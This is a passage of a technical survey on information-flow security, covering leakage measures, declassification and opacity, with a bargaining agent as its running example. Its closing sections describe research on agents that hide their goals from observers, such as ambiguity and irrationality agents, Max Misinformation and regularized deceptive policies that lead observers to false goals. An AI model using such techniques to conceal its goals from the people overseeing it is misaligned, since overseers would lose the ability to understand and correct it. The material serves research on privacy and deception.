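A buyer who makes several offers can fix them all in advance or choose each one after hearing the last reply. If the buyer fixes three offers, such as 2, 4 and 6, the replies depend only on how many are high enough, so there are four possible views and at most 2 bits of min-entropy leakage. An adaptive buyer who starts with 4 can halve the number of possible prices with each offer, which produces eight possible views and leaks all 3 bits.

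The adaptive buyer needs an agent that keeps answering after accepting an offer. If the first acceptance ends the bargaining, only a refusal can lead to another offer, so three offers produce at most four views. Choosing the offers adaptively then gains nothing by this measure.

Boreale and Pampaloni, in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, show how large the gap between adaptive and non-adaptive observers can be. In their example, one of $N$ envelopes contains a secret bit, and each of the others contains the number of the envelope with the bit. A searcher who chooses each envelope after reading the previous one needs to open at most two, while one who must choose them all in advance can't use the hint and may have to open $N - 1$.

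They also prove that the gap is limited, because in a deterministic system a fixed list of every distinct question in the adaptive strategy leaks at least as much as the strategy itself. The buyer's three-step search chooses from seven possible offers, so a fixed list of the offers 1 to 7 also finds the price. In another example, an attacker tries to identify one of ten hospital patients from their postal code, age and discharge date. An adaptive strategy of two queries leaks 2.45 bits, and making all three queries in a fixed order leaks 2.92 bits.

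If a system answers with fresh noise each time, the fixed list may also have to repeat each question, because repetition can reveal more. A buyer who makes the noisy agent the same offer of 4 three times and believes the majority of replies is right about 84% of the time, up from 75% with a single offer. With enough repetitions, the buyer can become almost sure which half contains the price. In practice, a small $\varepsilon$ for each answer can also add up. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that Apple's system used a small $\varepsilon$ for each item of data but allowed a total as high as 16 per day, which would permit a probability ratio of almost nine million.

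Analyzing a large system may be infeasible even for one question. Boreale and Pampaloni show that if a compact formula describes the system, deciding whether any single question leaks anything is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Why allow any leakage

A statistical database must reveal something about its entries to be useful, and it is hard to stop running time or power consumption from depending on secrets. If some leakage is unavoidable, a designer needs a way to tell a tolerable system from a dangerous one.

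A cap on leakage limits how much an attacker's chance of naming a secret can grow. Suppose a password checker locks the account after three wrong attempts. The attacker can see one of four outcomes, succeeding on the first, second or third attempt or not at all. The attacker's chance of naming the password can therefore grow by at most a factor of four. With a million equally likely passwords, it rises from one in a million to at most four in a million.

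The bargaining agent's owner could likewise let each buyer make two offers and end the bargaining at the first acceptance. The buyer would then have three possible views, so the chance of guessing the price correctly would rise from 1/8 to at most 3/8, and the agent could still make sales. If an overseer has to learn something, the same measures could set a minimum for how much.

### Which fact leaked

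A cap on bits doesn't control which fact the observer learns. A cap of 1 bit allows the observer to learn either the odd-or-even fact or the reply to an offer of 4, even if the agent's owner considers only the reply sensitive.

A single cap can cover every fact about the secret. *An Operational Approach* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines maximal leakage as the largest factor by which the view can raise the chance of guessing any function of the secret. Later work expresses it in bits, and for the equally likely prices here it equals the min-entropy capacity. With a cap of 1 bit, the chance of guessing any fact about the price can at most double.

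This is strong protection for a long password but none for a fact that starts out fifty-fifty, because doubling a 50% chance of guessing correctly gives certainty. To keep the buyer's chance of guessing such a fact at or below 75%, the owner would need a cap of 0.585 bits. A gain function that scores only the sensitive fact lets the owner leave the other facts uncapped, but the owner must specify which fact is sensitive.

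### Rare disasters

Leakage measures that average over what an observer might see can also hide a rare but complete disclosure. Min-entropy is one of these measures. *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021) presents it as a worst-case measure, but it is worst-case only in assuming that the observer guesses as well as possible.

Saeidian and colleagues illustrate this with two channels that each leak exactly 1 bit about a secret with three equally likely values. In one, every output leaves the observer two-thirds sure of the secret. In the other, one output appears a sixth of the time and reveals the secret with certainty. They argue that an average may be inadequate in fields such as healthcare. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) likewise warns that rare, revealing outputs can make average measures severely underestimate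 the risk.

Their remedy is to measure each view separately. Pointwise maximal leakage takes the secret whose probability has grown by the largest factor:

$$\ell(v) = \log_2 \max_s \frac{P(s \mid v)}{P(s)}$$

If the agent accepts an offer of 1, the probability that the price is 1 rises from 1/8 to 1, so this view leaks 3 bits. A refusal leaks 0.19 bits. A designer can cap the leakage of every view, or let views exceed the cap with some small probability. Under the second option, processing the output further can produce a system that no longer meets the guarantee.

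If leakage is measured as the drop in Shannon entropy, a single run can have negative leakage even though the observer has learned something. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, discuss an example in which a secret code is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. A program reveals that the code is not 00. The observer has learned that the first digit is 1, but now considers two codes equally likely after being nearly sure of one. Entropy has risen from 0.67 bits to 1, so the measured leakage is −0.33 bits.

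Soares and colleagues trace the problem to using the same distribution to represent the observer's beliefs and to judge how well the observer does. Given what was still possible in that run, the old best guess of 00 was certain to fail, and the new guess succeeds half the time. Pointwise maximal leakage also avoids the negative figure and is 3 bits for this view.

### Wrong priors

The prior can be wrong because the designer doesn't know what the observer believes, or because the observer believes something false. Capacity partly addresses the first problem by limiting the factor by which the observer's chance of success can grow, but it doesn't limit the chance itself. If the former employee's tip that the price is 5 or 6 is correct, and the two are equally likely, the buyer already has a one-half chance of guessing the price, and an offer of 5 reveals it with a single bit.

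Clarkson, Myers and Schneider proposed handling false beliefs by measuring how much closer the view brings the observer's beliefs to the truth. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone (2016), in *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information*, combine this idea with vulnerability. In their measure, the observer chooses the guess they think most likely, and the true probabilities determine how often it succeeds.

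For example, a buyer might be convinced that the price is odd when it is 6. The agent refuses an offer of 4. This refusal fits a price of 5 or 7, so the buyer guesses one of those and gets it wrong without discovering the mistaken belief. Hamadou and colleagues find that a program can do better than another against one set of beliefs but worse against a different set.

A designer would be unwise to rely on an observer's mistaken beliefs, since the observer may later get better information. Given the same view, an observer with a mistaken prior never guesses better on average than one with the correct prior. Calculating leakage with the correct prior therefore gives an upper limit on the chance of a correct guess, as long as the designer knows that prior.

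## Releasing named facts and nothing else (declassification)

A cap on leakage limits how much an observer learns, but not which facts. Under declassification, the designer names the facts a system may release, and the system must reveal nothing else about the secret.

The case for declassification is that many useful systems exist to release some confidential information. Sabelfeld and Sands cite publishing the average salary from a confidential database and selling information that the customer sees only after paying. Both violate noninterference, and a leakage cap high enough to allow the average could also allow the release of a fact about a single employee.

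Sabelfeld and Sands sort the many proposed definitions of declassification by four questions: what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. Most definitions cover only one or two of these, and an attacker can exploit the rest.

### What the system releases

Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, propose a definition called delimited release, in which the programmer marks certain expressions over the secret as "escape hatches". An observer may learn the values of these expressions and nothing more. If the hatches are $e_1, \dots, e_n$, then any two secrets $s$ and $s'$ must satisfy

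$$e_1(s) = e_1(s'),\ \dots,\ e_n(s) = e_n(s') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{view}(s) = \text{view}(s')$$

when the public inputs are the same. In other words, if two secrets agree on every hatch, they must give the observer the same view. With no hatches, all secrets agree trivially and the definition reduces to noninterference.

Suppose the bargaining agent's owner declares one hatch, which releases whether the reserve price is at most 4. An agent that answers only an offer of 4 passes, because its reply reveals exactly this fact. If it also answers an offer of 2 by its usual rule, it fails, because its replies then distinguish reserve prices that the hatch does not. Prices of 2 and 3 are both at most 4, but the agent accepts an offer of 2 when its price is 2 and refuses it when its price is 3.

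The agent could answer any number of offers and still comply by acting as though its reserve price were 4 whenever the true price is 4 or less, and 8 otherwise. A buyer who offers 6 would then get the item in four of the eight cases, compared with six for the ordinary agent and none for the agent that satisfies noninterference. By adapting each offer to earlier answers, a buyer can learn all 3 bits from an ordinary agent that keeps answering, but only the declared fact from this one.

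Within each group of prices, the guarantee is as strong as noninterference. No view can change the buyer's odds between two prices in the same group, whatever the buyer believed beforehand.

A hatch can also combine secret and public data, which allows conditional release. For example, the owner could declare an expression that equals the exact price if a buyer's deposit has arrived and 0 otherwise, so that only buyers who have paid a deposit learn the price. But Sabelfeld and Myers acknowledge that their definition can't express a policy of releasing either of two secrets but not both, because once both are hatches, a program may reveal both.

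Delimited release is good at catching laundering, in which an attacker uses a permitted release to extract something else. Suppose a program may release the average of several salaries. An attacker makes it overwrite every salary with one employee's salary and then compute the average, which now equals that salary. The program still appears to release only the declared expression, but delimited release rejects it because the permission covers only the average of the initial salaries. If two employees earn 2 and 3, swapping their salaries leaves the initial average unchanged, but the attacker's program publishes 2 in one case and 3 in the other.

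Sabelfeld and Myers also provide a type system, a set of rules that a compiler can check without running the program. The main rule forbids a program from changing a variable before using it in a hatch. This is stricter than necessary. If the hatch is a secret number, a program that replaces the number with its parity and releases the result reveals less than the policy allows, but the type system still rejects it.

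### Why releasing a hash can license releasing the password

A hash function turns a password into a scrambled string that should be infeasible to reverse. Login systems commonly store the hash instead of the password, so it seems natural to declare the hash an escape hatch.

However, delimited release considers only which secrets a hatch distinguishes, not how hard it is to work back from the hatch's value to the secret. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a program whose hatch is a password's hash. The program publishes the hash, checks whether any other password shares it, and publishes the password itself if none does. This satisfies delimited release because the definition places no restriction on secrets with different hatch values, and the program publishes a password only when every other password has a different hash.

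This verdict is plainly wrong for a long, random password, because publishing the password is far worse than publishing its hash. It would be about right for the bargaining agent, because if the agent published an ordinary hash of its reserve price, the buyer could hash the numbers 1 to 8 and see which result matched.

### Who controls the release

A shop's policy might allow its software to reveal at most four digits of a customer's card number to its logs at each purchase. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that this policy does not specify who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them can request four different digits each time and learn all 16 digits after four purchases, even though each purchase complied with the policy.

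Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, address this problem by comparing two kinds of attacker. A passive attacker only watches the system, while an active one can also change some of its data or code. Declassification is robust if the active attacker learns no more than the passive one. Write $\text{view}_a(s)$ for what the attacker sees under attack $a$ when the secret is $s$. Leaving aside runs that never finish, robustness requires for all attacks $a$ and $a'$ and all secrets $s$ and $s'$ that

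$$\text{view}_a(s) = \text{view}_a(s') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{view}_{a'}(s) = \text{view}_{a'}(s')$$

Two card numbers that differ only in the last digit look the same to an attacker who asks for the first four digits, but not to one who asks for the last four. The shop's software therefore fails. It would pass if it logged the last four digits no matter what the attacker did.

The two-price agent fails too, because the buyer decides whether the agent releases anything. The agent refuses an offer of 3 whatever its price, but its reply to an offer of 4 reveals the declared fact, which is whether its price is at most 4. The agent could fix this by announcing that fact at the outset. The buyer could then learn nothing more by making offers.

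If a system is robust, an analyst needs to examine only what it reveals when the attacker does nothing, instead of considering every possible attack. But robustness does not limit what the system reveals in that case, so an agent that prints its exact price at the outset is still robust.

The criterion can also be too strict. A vendor might offer two confidential reports and let the customer choose which to buy. The choice affects what the program releases, so the program isn't robust, though the vendor is happy to sell either report. Myers and colleagues therefore let the programmer "endorse" the customer's choice, marking it as something an outsider may influence. They call this weaker guarantee qualified robustness.

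Control is harder to settle when data belongs to several people. *Decentralized Delimited Release* presents a monitor that respects the policies of several parties while preventing laundering, and lets them add new policies as the program runs. The monitor is conservative, so it blocks some secure runs.

### Where secrets pass through

Rushby considers a device that encrypts messages before sending them over a network. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit. The header goes through a separate bypass, because it has to stay readable for the network to deliver the message. The plaintext side must be able to affect the network side, but only through these two components.

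Ordinary noninterference can't express the policy an encryption device needs. Forbidding the plaintext side from affecting the network side would stop the device from working, and permitting it would also allow a direct connection that skips the encryption. Rushby's answer is intransitive noninterference, which in its simplest form lets High affect a trusted downgrader and the downgrader affect Low, but doesn't let High affect Low directly.

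The intransitive test, which Rushby takes from earlier work by Haigh and Young, deletes only those of High's commands that are not followed by a downgrader command, whereas the ordinary test deletes them all. Suppose the agent's principal sets the reserve price to 6, the downgrader acts, and the principal then changes the price to 3. The test keeps the first command and deletes the second, so the buyer's view may reflect the 6 but not the 3 until the downgrader acts again.

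Proofs can still proceed one step at a time if one of the unwinding conditions is changed. If two states look the same both to Low and to whoever issues a command, they must still look the same to Low after the command. The downgrader's commands may therefore reveal to Low a difference that the downgrader could already see. Rushby checked the resulting theorem by computer and showed that the new definition agrees with the old one for policies that don't require information to pass through a downgrader.

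For the bargaining agent, the downgrader could be a small component that reads the reserve price and outputs to the rest of the program only whether the price is at most 4. The owner would then have to trust much less code. However, intransitive noninterference doesn't restrict what the downgrader passes on, so a downgrader that forwarded the exact price would also satisfy it. Rushby says that specifying what such components must do is a separate problem.

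An attacker can exploit this gap even if the downgrader works as designed. Myers and colleagues describe an attack on a password checker that may release whether a guess matches. The attacker feeds it a different secret in place of the password, along with a guess at that secret. A typical intransitive noninterference model permits this because the information leaves through the approved component, but robust declassification forbids it because the attacker controls the guess.

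Some definitions cover more than one of the four dimensions. *Controlling the what and where of declassification in language-based security* (Mantel, 2007) proposes three conditions that control what a program releases and where, and proves a type-based analysis sound for more than one dimension.

### When the observer may learn more

Some releases are acceptable only after another event. For instance, a software vendor may want to release a license key only after confirming payment. Sabelfeld and Sands also classify computational guarantees under "when", because such guarantees ensure that an attacker would take infeasibly long to extract the secret.

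Gradual release, which Askarov and Sabelfeld built on their definition of knowledge, controls the points at which an observer may learn something. Let $K_i$ be the set of secrets consistent with the first $i$ outputs. The programmer marks some outputs as releases, and the definition requires that

$$K_i = K_{i-1} \quad \text{unless output } i \text{ is a marked release}$$

Suppose an ordinary agent has a reserve price of 3 and marks its reply to an offer of 4 but not its reply to an offer of 2. The first reply narrows the buyer's set of possible prices from eight to {1, 2, 3, 4}, which the mark permits. The second narrows it to {3, 4} without a mark, so the agent fails. The agent could repeat its reply to the offer of 4 without a mark, because the buyer would learn nothing new.

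Gradual release catches some programs that delimited release misses. Suppose an agent saves a copy of its price, sets the original variable to 0 and releases that 0 through a marked command. It then restores the price and prints it without a mark. Delimited release accepts this because the hatch is the variable that held the price at the start, so the policy allows the buyer to learn the price. Gradual release rejects it because the buyer first learns the price from an unmarked output.

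The definition also handles encryption better than a hatch on a ciphertext would. Publishing a ciphertext under a secret key leaves the observer's knowledge unchanged, and releasing the key counts as a marked release. A distributor can therefore send out an encrypted film in advance and publish the key on the release date. A program that published the unencrypted film before releasing the key would violate the definition.

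Gradual release controls when knowledge may grow, but Askarov and Sabelfeld class it as mainly a "where" policy because the marks sit on particular commands in the code. It doesn't restrict what a marked command reveals. They suggest adding an ordered list of escape hatches, so that each release may reveal only the next item.

The definitions are compatible in simple cases. Suppose an agent uses a marked command to announce whether its price is at most 4, then trades at 4 or 8 accordingly. The agent satisfies delimited release, robust declassification and gradual release. If a separate downgrader supplies the fact, the agent can also satisfy intransitive noninterference.

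### Four checks on a definition

With so many definitions available, Sabelfeld and Sands propose four principles for finding weaknesses in them.

Semantic consistency requires that a program's security verdict stay the same when a part containing no declassification is rewritten without changing what it does. This rules out definitions that depend on how the code is written. For example, a policy might allow a secret $h$ to leave only through a function $f$ that returns its input unchanged. A definition that checks for $f$ in the code would accept a program that publishes $f(h)$ and reject one that publishes $h$, though the two do the same thing.

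By the principle of conservativity, a program without declassification should count as secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference. Sabelfeld and Sands found a definition that violates this principle because it relies on a type system. The definition rejects a program that changes a public variable only if a secret number is greater than itself, even though this can never happen and the program therefore satisfies noninterference.

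Monotonicity of release means that marking more outputs as releases can't make a secure program insecure. One version of intransitive noninterference breaks this rule because it assumes that observers can see when a marked command runs, even if the command releases nothing. This definition rejects a program that performs the same harmless assignment in every case but marks it as a release only when a secret number is 42. It accepts the same program without the mark.

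The last principle, non-occlusion, is that a permitted release must not hide another leak. Sabelfeld and Sands illustrate it with a naive definition that compares pairs of runs and excuses any difference if either run contains a declassification. This definition satisfies the other three principles, but an agent that releases the declared fact could also print its exact price and still pass.

Delimited release has a milder form of the same fault. A program can publish the square of a secret through an ordinary command and still pass if a marked release of the square appears in a branch that never runs. The observer learns only what the policy allows, but learns it through a command that the programmer did not mark as a release.

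Sabelfeld and Sands offer the principles as sanity checks and accept that some useful definitions will violate them. A violation is a reason to look for a vulnerability and to explain why it is tolerable.

### Whether the policy is wise

All these definitions can be used to verify that a system follows its policy, but not to judge whether the policy is good. If the bargaining agent's owner declares the exact price as an escape hatch, the agent satisfies delimited release even if it prints the price.

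Bad policies can be harder to spot than this one. An owner might declare seven hatches that reveal whether the price is at most 1, at most 2, and so on up to 7. Each looks modest, but together they determine the price, so the ordinary agent satisfies the policy no matter how many offers it answers. Sabelfeld and Sands similarly note that a function that tests whether a secret equals a given value can in principle reveal the whole secret if an attacker uses it often enough.

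A single hatch, like a single leaked bit, can reveal the exact price to a buyer who has already heard that it is 4 or 5.

Sabelfeld and Sands agree that it is important to know why a system releases information, but they argue that the answer depends on the application and that designers should settle it before anyone writes code. On this view, the formal definitions are meant to ensure that the program does what the reviewed policy says. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a program that replaces a secret number with its parity and then releases whether the result is 1. Someone reading the declared hatch would think that observers learn whether the original number was 1, but they learn whether it was odd. Delimited release rejects the program until the programmer declares the parity itself.

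A program's list of releases can be short enough to review, and reviewing it is much easier than reviewing the whole program. *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice*, a set of lecture slides, describes a poker program for players who don't trust one another. The program has about 4,500 lines of code and 14 points of declassification, and the slides list what each point releases, who controls it and where it occurs. Some of the data is naturally public, such as a key for checking signatures. The players' secret encryption keys are more sensitive, but the program releases them only at the verification stage.

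This approach works well when the releases are few and a reviewer can work out what they imply together. Leakage measures can help the reviewer do that, since they would show that the seven modest hatches together release all 3 bits of the price. The approach works less well when a language model decides case by case what to disclose, because there may be no fixed expression to review. Myers and colleagues doubt that designers can usually state a complete release policy precisely, let alone prove that a system follows it. They recommend enforcing the policy's most important aspects instead, and offer robustness as one of them.

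## Keeping an observer from certainty about an agent's state or goals (opacity)

A declassification policy lists what a system may release, and everything else stays secret. Under opacity, the designer instead names a secret fact, for example that the reserve price is 8. The observer may learn anything else, as long as they can never be certain that this fact is true.

Shi, Bu and Fu (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes*, trace the idea to work by Mazaré in 2004. Let $\varphi$ be the set of possible runs in which the secret fact holds. The fact is opaque if

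$$\forall r \in \varphi \;\; \exists r' \notin \varphi : \; \text{view}(r) = \text{view}(r')$$

Every run in which the fact holds must have a cover, meaning a run in which the fact does not hold but the observer sees the same thing.

If the ordinary bargaining agent refuses an offer of 7, its price must be 8. The fact that its price is 8 isn't opaque, because no other price would lead to the same refusal. A reply to an offer of 4 leaves four possible prices, so an observer can't be certain which one is the agent's.

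The definition requires a fact to be opaque, but not its opposite. It therefore allows the buyer to become certain that the price is not 8 when the agent accepts an offer of 7. A designer who objects to this can use the symmetrical version in *Probabilistic Opacity for Markov Decision Processes* (Bérard, Chatterjee and Sznajder, 2014), which requires both to be opaque.

### Which moment the secret concerns

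Much of the research on opacity comes from control theory, where the secret is usually that a machine is in one of a particular set of states. The observer can list the states consistent with what they have seen. Because the state may change as the machine runs, *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) distinguishes several forms of opacity. Current-state opacity means that the observer is never certain that the machine is in a secret state now, and initial-state opacity means that they are never certain that it started in one.

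Suppose the principal can secretly lower the reserve price after each reply. When the agent refuses an offer of 7, the buyer knows that the price started at 8. The agent therefore violates initial-state opacity. But the buyer can't be certain that the price is still 8, so the agent can satisfy current-state opacity.

K-step opacity also covers the recent past. If the system passes through a secret state, the observer must not become certain of this within the next K steps. An agent that published each day's price ten days later, and revealed nothing else, would satisfy nine-step opacity but not ten-step opacity. Under infinite-step opacity, it could never publish a secret price.

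Opacity can be slow to check because every secret run must have a non-secret run that looks the same to the observer. The direct method tracks every set of states that the observer might consider possible. Eight states give up to 255 such sets, and each further state roughly doubles the maximum. Yin notes that the problem is PSPACE-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

### What an opaque agent can still do

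The main argument for opacity is that it protects the facts that matter and otherwise leaves the agent free to act. If the owner wants to hide only that the price is 8, the only change needed is that an agent with a price of 7 also refuses offers of 7. If a buyer offers 6, this agent sells as often as the ordinary one, and more often than either the agent that trades only at 4 or 8 or the agent that satisfies noninterference.

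The agent can hide every exact reserve price while giving up only a little more. It can round odd prices up, trading at 2, 4, 6 or 8. However many offers the buyer makes, two reserve prices always remain possible. The agent loses a sale only when the best offer equals an odd reserve price.

A cover works only if the observer believes it could have happened. Suppose an agent's code lets it refuse any offer when it is busy, but its owner adds a controller that never lets it be busy. A buyer who knows only the original code will think a refusal of 7 might come from a busy agent with a lower price, while a buyer who also knows about the controller will conclude that the price is 8. Yin explains that opacity is much harder to enforce against an observer who knows about the controller, because every change to the controller also changes what that observer can infer.

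Even a system that isn't opaque may be able to keep its secret by choosing its actions carefully. Huang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Existential Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems with State Observations*, describe a robot that wants to hide a visit to a secret room. If it goes there at once and then moves on, the observer's readings fit no other route. If it waits one step first, the readings also fit a route that avoids the room. Huang and colleagues call a system existentially opaque if at least one secret run produces readings that also fit a non-secret run. This property is much weaker than opacity, and it helps only if the robot can choose such a run and the observer thinks it might have avoided the room.

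### An observer who is 99% sure

Opacity can be a poor guarantee when a system involves chance. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025) give the example of two runs that look the same to the observer. The run that includes the secret state has probability 0.99, and the run that avoids it has probability 0.01. The secret counts as opaque because the second run is possible, but the observer can be 99% sure that the system visited the secret state.

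A bargaining agent could exploit this gap by announcing its true price 99% of the time and one of the other seven prices otherwise. Every price would be opaque, yet the buyer's uncertainty would fall from 3 bits to about 0.11.

Outside knowledge can also rule out a cover. If a buyer has heard that the price is even, the agent that rounds its prices reveals a price of 8 by refusing an offer of 6. Noninterference avoids this weakness because its guarantee holds whatever the observer already knows.

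One way to add probabilities is to measure probabilistic disclosure, which Bérard and colleagues define as the total probability of the runs that prove the secret fact to an observer. For the ordinary agent, the disclosure of a price of 8 is 1/8 if a buyer offers 7 and zero if the buyer offers only 4.

Bérard and colleagues study this measure in Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential choice. At each step a scheduler chooses an action, and the next state depends on the action and on chance. They consider the worst case, in which the scheduler chooses actions to help the observer learn the secret.

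If the scheduler can see the full state, an algorithm can compute the worst-case disclosure in time polynomial in the size of the system but exponential in the size of the secret's description. If the scheduler sees only part of the state, no algorithm can compute the worst-case disclosure in every case, and even determining whether it exceeds a given threshold is undecidable.

If the scheduler has only finite memory, an algorithm can still decide whether some scheduler reveals the secret with probability 1, and whether all of them reveal it with probability 0. Both problems are EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

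The objection about near-certainty still applies to probabilistic disclosure, which counts only runs that prove the secret. The agent that announces its true price 99% of the time therefore has a disclosure of zero.

Shi and colleagues use entropy to address near-certainty. Their agent maximizes the observer's average remaining uncertainty about the secret while still earning a required reward. They assume the observer knows the agent's policy, and they show that memory can help such an agent. In their example, an agent has two steps in which to wait or move. Moving takes it at random to one of two final states, one of which is secret. Each final state has a sensor with a 50% chance of detecting the agent at each step.

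If the agent has no memory, it must use the same probability of moving at both steps, and the observer keeps at most about 0.41 bits of uncertainty. An agent with memory can always wait once and then move, which gives the sensors only one chance to detect it and leaves the observer with 0.5 bits.

This policy still violates opacity, because in one run out of four a sensor proves that the agent reached the secret state. Opacity forbids certainty but allows near-certainty. A cap on pointwise maximal leakage, which applies to each view separately, can limit both.

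Withholding a secret from an agent may not stop the agent from revealing it. In *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, Cundy and Ermon (2020) explain that a program that assigns shifts without seeing medical records may still reveal employees' medical conditions, because it uses related facts such as their availability. Cundy and Ermon instead train agents to limit the mutual information between each action and the sensitive state. Such an agent might buy assistive equipment so that the shifts no longer need to depend on anyone's condition. This limit holds regardless of the observer's computing power, but someone who sees many actions may learn more than someone who sees one. In *Indistinguishable Agents*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents with a penalty that covers everything an observer sees.

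### Inferring goals from behavior

An agent may also want to hide its goals. Researchers usually represent goals with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. Reinforcement learning finds behavior that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

In a common version, the observer assumes that the agent is more likely to choose courses of action that earn more. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward from a course of action $\tau$, then in a simple setting

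$$P(\tau) \propto e^{R(\tau)}$$

The observer then searches for the reward function that makes the observed behavior most likely.

Usually, more than one reward function fits an agent's observed behavior. One seller's reward might be the sale price minus its reserve price. Another might gain one point for any sale at or above its reserve price and lose one for any sale below it. If offers come one at a time, both sellers can follow the bargaining agent's rule exactly, so their replies don't reveal whether they would rather sell for 8 than for 6.

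More data can't always resolve the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even an observer who knows how the environment works can recover the reward only up to a "potential", a number $\Phi(s)$ attached to each state. If $\beta$ is the discount applied to later rewards, the new reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ can be written as

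$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \beta\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the sum of discounted rewards over an endless run, the extra terms cancel except for the one at the start. This changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the agent has no reason to behave differently. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behavior also provides no information about rewards in situations the agent never reaches.

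The exact reward function is therefore opaque in a literal sense, because other reward functions always fit the same behavior. This is little protection if they all give the same answer to the observer's question. Adding a potential never changes which of two policies is better, so an observer can learn the agent's priorities without learning the exact rewards.

Observers can also narrow the possibilities by making assumptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that an agent's rewards rarely change. But in games, where the agents respond to one another, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that watching one fixed pair of policies may not be enough even to predict an agent's best responses.

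### Early attempts to hide a reward function

In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied agents traveling to one of several possible destinations. Their "ambiguity" agent chose steps toward its real destination that kept an observer as uncertain as possible about where it was going. It stopped considering false destinations once they had become implausible. Their "irrationality" agent mixed efficient steps with steps that made little sense for any destination.

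They first tested the agents against a goal-recognition algorithm, using 40 path-planning layouts and 10 Pacman maps. The score was the highest probability the algorithm gave to any wrong goal, minus the probability it gave to the right one. An honest agent averaged −0.24 and the ambiguity agent −0.16. Two versions of the irrationality agent averaged −0.13 and −0.009. The algorithm still favored the true goal on average, though only barely in the last case. Some of the more irrational agent's paths were over four times as long as the honest agent's.

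Liu and colleagues then showed path-planning examples to 69 people, who each judged 38 partial paths and knew that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the path, their accuracy was close to chance. The deceptive agents' destinations were generally harder to identify than the honest agent's, especially when there were five possible destinations. With three destinations and three-quarters of the path visible, however, people were slightly more accurate about the ambiguity agent than about the honest one. The difference was less than 3%, and Liu and colleagues attribute it mostly to noise.

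These observers saw only part of one journey at a time and chose from a short list of goals. Someone who watches an agent for longer, or has its whole policy, can learn more. Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tested that case in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, using agents trained with differential privacy. They tested eight kinds of private policy on 24 maps of FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid. They tried nine privacy settings, from heavy noise to none, and repeated each experiment ten times.

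An attacker who knew the map and the policy used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the reward. Prakash and colleagues found no clear relationship between the strength of the privacy setting and the size of the reconstruction error. If the noise had protected the reward, stronger settings should have produced larger errors. The reconstructions were imperfect, but they were about as good with heavy noise as with none.

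Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, argue that the noise used in differential privacy can hide a reward function's exact numbers without hiding the agent's preferences. The noise makes reward functions with similar numbers hard to tell apart, but those functions may rank policies the same way.

### Why randomness preserves the ranking

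Another defense is for the agent to act as randomly as possible while still earning a required reward. Chirra and colleagues proved that this fails against an observer who knows how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the agent earns more than it would by acting completely at random, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward function.

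The proof turns the reward requirement into a weight. For some positive number $\lambda$, the agent's policy is the one that maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] + \text{entropy}$$

The observer assumes that the agent behaves this way but doesn't know the agent's reward, so it finds a reward function that produces the same policy. An earlier result by Skalse and Abate implies that two reward functions that produce the same policy in this way must rank all policies identically.

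For example, suppose a seller chooses among buyers who offer 4, 5 and 6, and sells to them 30%, 33% and 37% of the time. The choice is close to random, but the seller still picks higher offers more often. Each extra unit of money multiplies the probability by about 1.1, so an observer can also infer that the seller values the step from 4 to 5 as much as the step from 5 to 6. More randomness brings the percentages closer together but doesn't change their order until the choice is completely random.

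An observer might need many sales to tell 33% from 37%. But when Chirra and colleagues gave an observer only ten demonstrations in each of three kinds of environment, the observer recovered a reward good enough to produce nearly optimal behavior, even when the agent's own required reward was very low.

### Misleading the observer

Chirra and colleagues' alternative, Max Misinformation, gives the agent an "anti-reward" for visiting places that an efficient agent would avoid. The agent maximizes this anti-reward while still earning the required amount of real reward. It visits a mixture of valuable and worthless places, so the observer has trouble telling which are which.

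Max Misinformation protected the reward far better than randomness did, but its advantage over a method based on differential privacy was smaller. In FrozenLake, the correlation between the true and recovered rewards was 0.05 for the best version of Max Misinformation and 0.11 for the differential privacy method. Another version of Max Misinformation did worse than both, at 0.34.

Chirra and colleagues also tested observers who suspected deception. These observers sorted the visited places into clusters and tried to explain only one cluster, but did no better than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. But they didn't try to reverse the agent's actual algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward would stay hidden from an observer who knew the code.

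Later work has made deception easier to control and reduced the reward an agent loses by deceiving. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) presents methods that can lead an observer to infer any false goal, to infer a particular false goal, or to believe that a real and a false goal explain the behavior equally well. The last option is closest to opacity. In simulations of network defense, all three misled the observers while the agents kept at least 98% of the best possible reward. The paper also proves limits on how much reward an agent can lose by using these methods.

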